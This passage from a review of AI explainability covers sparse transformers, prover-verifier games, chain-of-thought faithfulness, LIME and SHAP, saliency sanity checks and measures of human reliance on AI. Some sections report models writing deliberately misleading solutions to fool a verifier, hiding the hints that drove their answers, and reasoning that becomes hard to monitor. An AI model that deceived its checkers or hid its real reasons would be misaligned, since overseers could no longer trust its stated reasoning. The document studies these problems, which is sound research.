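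Even the simplest circuit is connected to the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, of which the task uses only 9. The corresponding parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task in advance. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set of items, is only partly understood.

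*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary transformer.

### What the zeros cost

In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. The researchers also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

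An additive model or a small tree may lose a few points of accuracy on tabular data, but the drawback here is the expense of running the model. Two models can score equally on a fixed test even though one costs hundreds of times more to run. A developer with a fixed budget who chose the more expensive kind would have to accept a far weaker model.

Gao and colleagues see more promise in using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' internal numbers. When they changed the number that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar experiment on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary and tested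 only very simple behaviour. Used this way, the sparse model is also a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, with the usual risk of low fidelity.

### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Language models often solve problems better when they write intermediate steps before the answer, a technique called *chain of thought*. The steps may help a person check the answer, but only if they are legible, meaning that the person can follow them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training can destroy legibility. They rewarded a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many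 errors when they judged these solutions, according to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

To keep the solutions legible, the researchers trained two models against each other. The larger model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and the smaller one, the *verifier*, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, training the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover. The prover is randomly instructed to be helpful or misleading. In both roles it should convince the verifier, using correct solutions when helpful and wrong ones when misleading.

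Training goes through several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds, and the researchers know the right answers.
2. The prover practises both roles on other problems, and the verifier's scores determine its rewards.
3. The new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, join the examples for the next round. Both models then start again from their original state.

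A trick that fooled the verifier in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next. The misleading prover has to find new mistakes that the verifier will miss, and the verifier has to check more of the reasoning.

The reward depends on the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of all the prover's attempts at the problem in the same role, including that solution. If the difference is zero or negative, the reward is −1. If it is positive, the prover receives that amount when the solution suits its role and loses that amount when it does not. Suppose the prover writes four solutions, and their average score is 0.5:

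| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in misleading role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clear | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, plausible | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, confusing | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, confusing | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct but confusing solution gets a lower reward than the plausible wrong one. The researchers chose this on purpose. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the two roles quickly developed different styles, and the researchers suspect the verifier could then tell solutions apart by style without learning to check them.

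The verifier's size also matters. Training became unstable when the verifier was only a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, and when it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. The researchers suggest that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier too similar to itself.

One problem shows how the misleading solutions changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early misleading solution set up the problem correctly but claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. A later one calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Its arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

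### The human test and the legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. They showed everyone equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so a person who approved everything would have scored 50 per cent. After excluding four people whose judgments were no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgments.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, they were as accurate as they had been with the starting model's solutions, and the prover solved many more problems than that model. The prover's training used no human judgments, so its legibility to a small verifier seems to have carried over to people. However, average accuracy does not separate over-reliance from under-reliance, and a user may care much more about one than the other.

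The evidence on misleading solutions is weaker and comes from a pilot study with ten judges. They became less accurate at assessing these solutions from round to round, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline. If the effect is real, the same training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model better at deceiving people.

The helpful prover remained less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss researchers call the *legibility tax*. OpenAI reports that the game kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness. This gap is far larger than most of the losses for tables or images. However,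 grade-school maths is only one easy task, and the training needs problems whose answers are known.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how much accuracy is lost by making solutions clear, because their prover had to use the same steps to find the answer and to convince the verifier. They suggested letting one model solve the problem however works best and training another to rewrite its solution clearly.

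Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, then froze it. A translator rewrites the solution for the verifier and gets the highest rewards only if it keeps the solver's answer. As in the original game, a misleading translator writes convincing arguments for wrong answers.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
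| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover doing both jobs | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, and the translated solutions became shorter and better organized. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check these solutions more accurately, so their results don't show how much legibility people gain. Their comparison may also exaggerate the benefit, because the single prover had no room to work out the problem before writing its proof. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. All the models were small and fairly old, and even the best got more than 40% of the problems wrong.

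The translator also changes what the written solution explains. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, which happened in 99.8 per cent of test cases. But the steps in between may have nothing to do with how the solver worked, so even a good proof can have low fidelity to the solver's reasoning.

### Whether written reasoning matches what the model computes

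Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legible reasoning, which lets a reader verify an answer however the model arrived at it, from an account of the model's actual reasons. An explanation in DARPA's sense has to give those reasons. A valid proof is enough for a maths problem, but if a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, a well-argued paragraph about income is of little use.

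Researchers cannot observe a large model's reasons directly, so they look for inconsistencies in its behaviour. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added superficial cues to prompts and found that models could follow a cue and then give other reasons for the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and models could still answer correctly. In those cases the answer did not depend on the altered steps, although the model may have used the same considerations without needing to write them down.

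In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39 per cent.

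How often a model mentions a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A figure for a model's fidelity therefore means little without the test that produced it. When a model uses a helpful hint without saying so, the omission is also easy to miss, because the answer is right and nobody has a reason to investigate.

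*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem on standard questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and supports it with different arguments. If a model said that one river is both longer and shorter than another, at least one of its arguments would be a rationalization. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

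All these tests can expose low fidelity, but passing them does not prove high fidelity. A model that mentions every hint researchers plant may still omit an influence that nobody thought to test. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports a related criticism, that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent rather than how the model works inside.

Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's working steps to be legible may teach it to hide its intentions. This is another reason they suggest a separate translator, which would leave the original steps available for monitoring. How useful those steps are depends on their *monitorability*. *Lie to Me* distinguishes this from fidelity, because reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra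 had become less monitorable.

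## Explaining a trained model without changing it

Every method so far changes how developers build or train the model, and some reduce its accuracy. Post-hoc explanations leave the trained model unchanged, so a hospital that adds them to its risk model gets the same predictions as before. However, the explanations may lack fidelity, meaning that they misdescribe how the model makes its predictions, and the hospital can't tell from the predictions when this happens.

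*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) distinguishes fidelity from accuracy. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from a label in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful explanation highlights the label, and an explanation that highlights the lungs is wrong even if it looks sensible.

### LIME

DARPA's example of model induction was LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It relies on the fact that a small enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. A simple linear model may therefore describe a complicated model well near one case, even if it fails elsewhere. To explain why a classifier assigned a text to a class, a program goes through four steps:

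1. It makes thousands of copies of the text and deletes random words from each. With a photograph, it greys out random patches.
2. It runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ determines how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. It selects a few important words, for example ten, and fits a linear model to the outputs, in which the closest copies count most. The coefficient of each word is its contribution.

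In 2016, explaining one prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one by a large image network took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge that no linear model will be faithful if the black box is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained. The choice of which parts of the input to vary can also hide the reason for a prediction. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches cannot reveal that the tint is the reason, because it covers the whole picture.

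Because the copies are random, two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook this uncertainty. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how explanations change when a developer sorts numerical features into bins. With five or more bins, binning changed LIME's explanations no more than rerunning LIME on identical data did. The three most important features stayed the same, so the noise matters mainly to users who look at lower-ranked features.

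### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among the players who earned it. Applied to a prediction, it is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join. Suppose a model has two features and these outputs:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| A only | 30 |
| B only | 20 |
| A and B | 60 |

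The explanation has to divide the difference between 60 and 10, which is 50. If A joins first, it raises the output from 10 to 30 and contributes 20. If it joins second, it raises the output from 20 to 60 and contributes 40. A's Shapley value is the average of the two contributions, 30. B contributes 10 if it joins first and 30 if it joins second, so its value is 20. The two values add up to 50.

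A alone adds 20 and B alone adds 10, but together they add 50. The extra 20 comes from their combination, and each feature gets half of it, so A's value is 30 and B's is 20. Someone who sees only these two values cannot tell that the features interact.

With M features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i.

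Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called their Shapley-value method SHAP. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive contributions with three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, an absent feature contributes nothing, and if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every combination of other features, that feature's contribution does not fall.

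Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of features. The 46 features of the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion combinations, so Lundberg and Lee's general method, Kernel SHAP, samples some of them. Like LIME, it fits a weighted linear model, but it chooses the weights so that the coefficients approximate the Shapley values. The linear model must exactly match the original model's outputs with no features and with all of them. In the example, this forces the two contributions to add up to 50, and contributions of 30 and 20 fit the other two outputs best.

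LIME's weights have no such justification. If each removed feature halves a copy's weight, LIME computes 33 for A and 23 for B from the same four outputs. LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original case, while the Shapley value averages over all orders of adding the features.

### What "absent" means

A model trained on 46 features needs 46 values, so a program cannot just leave one out. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a set of known features as the model's average output over cases that share those values. For a patient known only to be 80, this is the average over 80-year-olds. But few patients share several values, which makes the average hard to estimate. Lundberg and Lee therefore often treat the features as independent and fill in the unknown values with those of other people. This can produce impossible patients, such as a pregnant 80-year-old, who are unlike any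 in the model's training data.

The two approaches can give very different answers. Suppose a model uses only A, but B always has the same value as A in the data. The average output is 10 and the output for this case is 60. If the program fills the gaps at random, A gets 50 and B gets 0. If it averages over matching cases, knowing B reveals A, so either feature alone raises the output to 60 and each gets 25. The first answer is faithful to the model, which ignores B, but calculating it requires running the model on combinations that never occur. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result doesn't determine which approach to use, because it applies only after someone has chosen what "absent" means. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* also reports that this choice affects the contributions substantially.

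### Heatmaps, counterfactuals, examples and small trees

Other post-hoc explanations answer different questions:

| Explanation | Input | Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heatmap | An image and the network's internals | A value for each pixel | Where would a slight change affect the score most? |
| Counterfactual | A case, the model and a desired outcome | An altered case | What small change would lead to that outcome? |
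| Example-based | A case, the model and its training data | A few training cases | Which past cases are most similar or most influential? |
| Distilled tree | Many cases and the model's outputs for them | A small decision tree | Which rules roughly reproduce the model's answers? |

Heatmaps made from raw gradients usually look speckled, and several methods are meant to improve on them. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image, so that the values it assigns to the pixels sum to the difference between the two images' scores. Guided Backprop drops negative signals as it works back through the network, which gives sharper outlines. Grad-CAM, one of the methods in the HIVE study, uses a late layer and produces a coarser map.

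A counterfactual explanation might tell a rejected applicant that the bank's model would have approved the loan if her income had been £3,000 higher. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on the altered application. But many changes may reverse a decision, and some may be impossible for the applicant to make. Lei You (2024), in *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, used Shapley values to remove unnecessary changes. In tests on four datasets, the shortened explanations had the same effect with 26 to 45 per cent of the original changes.

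Example-based methods search for training cases that the network represents similarly to the input, or estimate how the prediction would change if a training case had been missing. A search after training can find a similar case that played no part in the decision, whereas ProtoPNet compares images as part of making its decision.

A developer can distil a black box into a small decision tree by training the tree on the black box's outputs instead of the true outcomes. The tree's fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree. Suppose a black box answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases correctly, and the tree agrees with it on 92. The tree's own accuracy could be anywhere from 82 to 98 per cent, depending on which model is right in the 8 cases where they disagree. Even where they agree, the tree may use different features. Rudin gives the example of a copy that uses race to imitate a model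 that does not.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can seldom check an explanation directly because, as *XAI-Units* (2025) notes, nobody knows the correct contributions to compare it with. One solution is to test the explanation method on a model that people can already read. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any product review. LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words, which is a good result, but the models were simple enough to understand without it.

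Another solution is to design the data so that the features that determine the class are known. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes images in which only a Tetris shape determines the class. Current explanation methods did not consistently highlight the shapes, and some did worse than an edge detector, which finds outlines without using the model.

Such tests also count it as an error when a method credits a *suppressor*, a feature that carries no information about the outcome but helps the model remove noise. For example, a model might predict the weight of flour in a bowl by subtracting the bowl's weight from the scale reading. The bowl's weight is unrelated to the amount of flour, but the model needs it to correct the reading. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that crediting suppressors makes explanations much less useful for diagnosing models, for science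 and for advising people how to change an outcome. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, reduced such errors by transforming the coefficients from LIME, Kernel SHAP or gradients.

But an explanation that credits the bowl's weight is right about the model, which does use it. It misleads only readers who take it to show what the amount of flour depends on. So a low score on these tests does not always mean low fidelity.

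### Tests that remove or change features

For models too complex to read, researchers often delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. They may also keep only those features and check whether the output stays the same.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measures the fidelity of LIME and SHAP with a rank-based score, where random explanations get about 0 and a perfect ranking would get 1. On California house prices, LIME scored 0.71 and SHAP 0.63. On wine quality, where the 11 chemical features are correlated, LIME scored 0.31 and SHAP 0.29. Both methods clearly beat chance, but scores differed more between datasets than between methods.

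SHAP did less well on features inside a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 such features with the effects of altering those features. The values were moderately correlated with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28) but had no significant relationship with their direction.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no method was best across all the conditions in its benchmark on tabular data. The ranking also depends on the measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes cases in which two measures of fidelity rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Some measures also favour certain methods by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that any method built to make its contributions add up correctly, such as SHAP, trivially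 passes a test of whether they do.

### Heatmaps of randomized networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the new heatmaps with the original. A heatmap that explains the trained network should change a great deal. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backprop produced almost the same heatmap even when every layer was random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible, although the pattern of evidence for and against the class was completely different.

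In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. Guided Backprop's heatmaps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the labels were now unrelated to the digits. They compared such heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, which also looks plausible but is useless for finding faults in a model.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may explain the failures. If a picture contains one centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, so its heatmap should look like the trained network's. They built images from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso when the network was trained and both objects when it was random,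 so it passed the check.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that pure noise does very well on the test because no two noisy pictures look alike. Plain gradients may pass partly because they are noisy. When the researchers replaced parts of images with blurred copies, Guided Backprop predicted the effect on the output better than plain gradients did. They also argued that a faithful heatmap should partly survive when only the upper layers are randomized, because those layers can respond only to what the intact lower layers pass on.

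This last argument does not apply when every layer is random, but Yona and Greenfeld's point about single objects might explain why Guided Backprop's pictures did not change. A method that fails the test should be investigated, but passing is weak evidence of fidelity. Recent work uses the test in this more limited way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary check, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs it but leaves out an image-similarity measure because of Binder and colleagues' findings.

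### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy appeared as a reason to refuse in one explanation and as a reason to approve in another.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. For individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. In 86 per cent of responses to a separate online study, people either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as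 picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP compares the case with an average. Both can be right about the bankruptcy, but a loan officer who does not know what each one measures may draw the wrong conclusion. Methods can also agree and still misrepresent the model. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that the owner of a biased model can make both methods produce innocent-looking explanations.

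*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This changes the model and may change its accuracy, so it loses the main advantage of post-hoc explanation.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied a single explanation method, SHAP, to different models and found that even models that made the same predictions got different explanations. Models can use different features to reach the same prediction, so this need not be a fault in SHAP. But an explanation of one accurate model may not hold for another, as one would expect from the Rashomon effect.

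### What a contribution does not reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a positive contribution from SHAP or Integrated Gradients does not reliably mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and that a contribution of zero does not reliably mean that the model ignores the feature, although people often read them that way. The proof covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for a baseline. It is linear if, in a model that only adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own curve.

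Suppose a lender's model uses only a credit score. It gives a 40 per cent chance of approval at the baseline score of 600 and 60 per cent at the applicant's score of 700. Any complete method must give the credit score a contribution of +20 percentage points. That contribution is the same whether the chance of approval is still rising at 700 or peaked at 680 and is now falling. In the second case, a slightly higher score would reduce the applicant's chance.

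The theorem extends this to flexible models with many features. For any contribution and any behaviour near the case, some model has both. A user who sees only the contribution therefore cannot be sure of doing better than a random guess:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the model lacks it. Both are worst-case values across all the models considered. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit.

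Training might rarely produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether a feature's contribution could be used to tell if increasing the feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because these tasks concern small changes to a feature. On the image datasets, where each feature was a single pixel, every method did about as well as guessing.

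The +20 points correctly compares the applicant with the baseline, but these results show that it is the wrong figure for deciding what to change. For that decision, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs, which can also be used to check a counterfactual explanation. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, more than 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change to ten pixels shifts the output by more than 1 per cent. This guarantee requires a limit on how abruptly the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

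## Measuring whether trust is appropriate

People may still follow a model when it is wrong, even if they have been given a faithful explanation of it. The easiest way to study their trust is to ask them about it, but their answers don't show whether the model deserves it.

### Trust ratings

A study by two Dublin universities asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that explanations raised confidence in the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

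These ratings suit a study of whether people see a process as fair, but the announcement includes no comparison between correct and mistaken rulings. Fewer appeals save everyone time when rulings are correct, but leave mistakes in place when they are not. Explanations that made trust more appropriate would discourage appeals against correct rulings more than appeals against mistaken ones. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust, but a court can be just as respectful when its ruling is wrong.

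Ratings are also a poor guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, 20 of which also collected ratings. They concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

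### Counting decisions

Some behavioural measures record how much people rely on a system's advice, regardless of whether the advice is right. The *agreement fraction* is the share of final decisions that match the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the *switch fraction* as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move towards the advice. Someone who values a house at £200,000, sees advice of £300,000 and settles on £250,000 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

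To judge whether reliance is appropriate, researchers have to look at correct and wrong advice separately. *Agreement with correct advice* is the share of the system's right answers that the user accepts. *Error recovery* is the share of its wrong answers that the user replaces with the right one. If a doctor replaces the system's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one, that does not count as error recovery.

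A single score that combines following correct advice with overriding wrong advice can hide how each changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

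Agreement with correct advice has a further weakness, because the person might have given the same answer without the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They proposed two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

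relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept the right answer / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

In plainer terms, these are the rates of switching correctly and of holding firm. When the person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so every disagreement counts towards one of the rates.

Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. This makes the effect of the advice clearer but misses mistakes they share, which may be especially hard to catch because no disagreement prompts the person to check. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments used Schemmer's approach and ten used an older one, which counts shared mistakes as over-reliance. The other two looked at whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. "Over-reliance" may therefore mean different things in different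 papers.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their rates on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the AI's answer, and half also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted by LIME.

| | Answer only | Answer with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Held firm when the AI was wrong | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

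People who saw only the AI's answer switched to it in 28 per cent of cases where it was wrong and 30 per cent where it was right, so they seem to have mostly kept their first answer whatever the quality of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 72 per cent of cases where people resisted wrong advice as a sign that they could recognize it. People who also saw highlighted words as an explanation switched in 31 per cent of cases where the AI was wrong and 39 per cent where it was right. The wider gap suggests that the explanations helped a little, although the increase in correct switching was only borderline significant. Trust ratings hardly differed, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change.

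### How the mix of cases changes the result

Explanations can make people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it is right, but less likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown explanations with examples switched correctly more often than people shown only which features mattered, but kept their own correct answer less often than people shown no explanation. Whether this trade-off raises accuracy depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the user.

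Suppose people disagree with an AI on 40 yes-or-no questions. Without explanations, they switch to the AI's answer in 80 per cent of the cases where it is right, and keep their own answer in 30 per cent of the cases where it is wrong. With explanations, these rates change to 90 per cent and 10 per cent.

| | Right answers without explanations | Right answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right in 30 of the 40 | 24 + 3 = 27 | 27 + 1 = 28 |
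| AI right in 20 of the 40 | 16 + 6 = 22 | 18 + 2 = 20 |

The explanations change behaviour in the same way in both experiments, but they add one right answer in one and remove two in the other. They make people 10 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it is right, and 20 points less likely to keep their own when the AI is wrong. The explanations therefore raise accuracy only if the AI is right in more than two thirds of the disagreements.

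The explanations do not help people tell good advice from bad in either experiment. Without them, people switch in 80 per cent of cases when the AI is right and 70 per cent when it is wrong. With them, people switch in 90 per cent of cases either way. The extra right answer comes from following the AI more often, and people who always followed it would get 30 right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which studies advice from language models, divides the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. In this example, the ratio falls from 1.14 to 1, so people become as likely to follow wrong advice as correct advice.

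Researchers often choose the mix of correct and wrong advice in an experiment. The AI in the hotel study was 86 per cent accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This gave them enough errors to study, but users of the real system would see far fewer. If a paper reports both rates, readers can estimate the effect on accuracy for another mix. The estimate assumes that people would behave the same way, but they may follow an AI more readily if they seldom see it fail.

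### Separating how often from when

Schemmer's rates are based on how each decision turned out, so a sensible decision can count as a mistake. For example, following a usually reliable navigation device counts as a mistake when the device happens to be wrong.

Guo, Wu and colleagues add in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that counting errors can lead to contradictory conclusions about reliance. In the example where the AI is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, people without explanations get 27 right. They would have got 30 right by always following the AI, which suggests that they rely on it too little. But 7 of their 13 errors come from following wrong advice, which suggests too much reliance.

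Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right about a given case and chooses accordingly. The comparison uses four scores:

- The *baseline* is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average.
- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI in as many disagreements as real people did, but chooses the right ones.
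- The *actual score* is what people achieved.

The shortfall from the benchmark then has two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the ideal decision-maker in the example can always tell who is right, the benchmark is 40 and the baseline is 30. Without explanations, people follow the AI 31 times. At best, those 31 would include all 30 cases where the AI is right and one where it is wrong, which gives 39 right answers.

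| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Times people follow the AI | 31 | 36 |
| Constrained benchmark | 39 | 34 |
| Actual score | 27 | 28 |
| Reliance loss | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Without explanations, people follow the AI about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. Adding explanations makes them follow it too often. They no longer distinguish good advice from bad, yet discrimination loss halves, because someone who nearly always follows the AI has few chances to pick the wrong cases. A lower discrimination loss therefore shows better judgement only if people follow the AI about as often as before.

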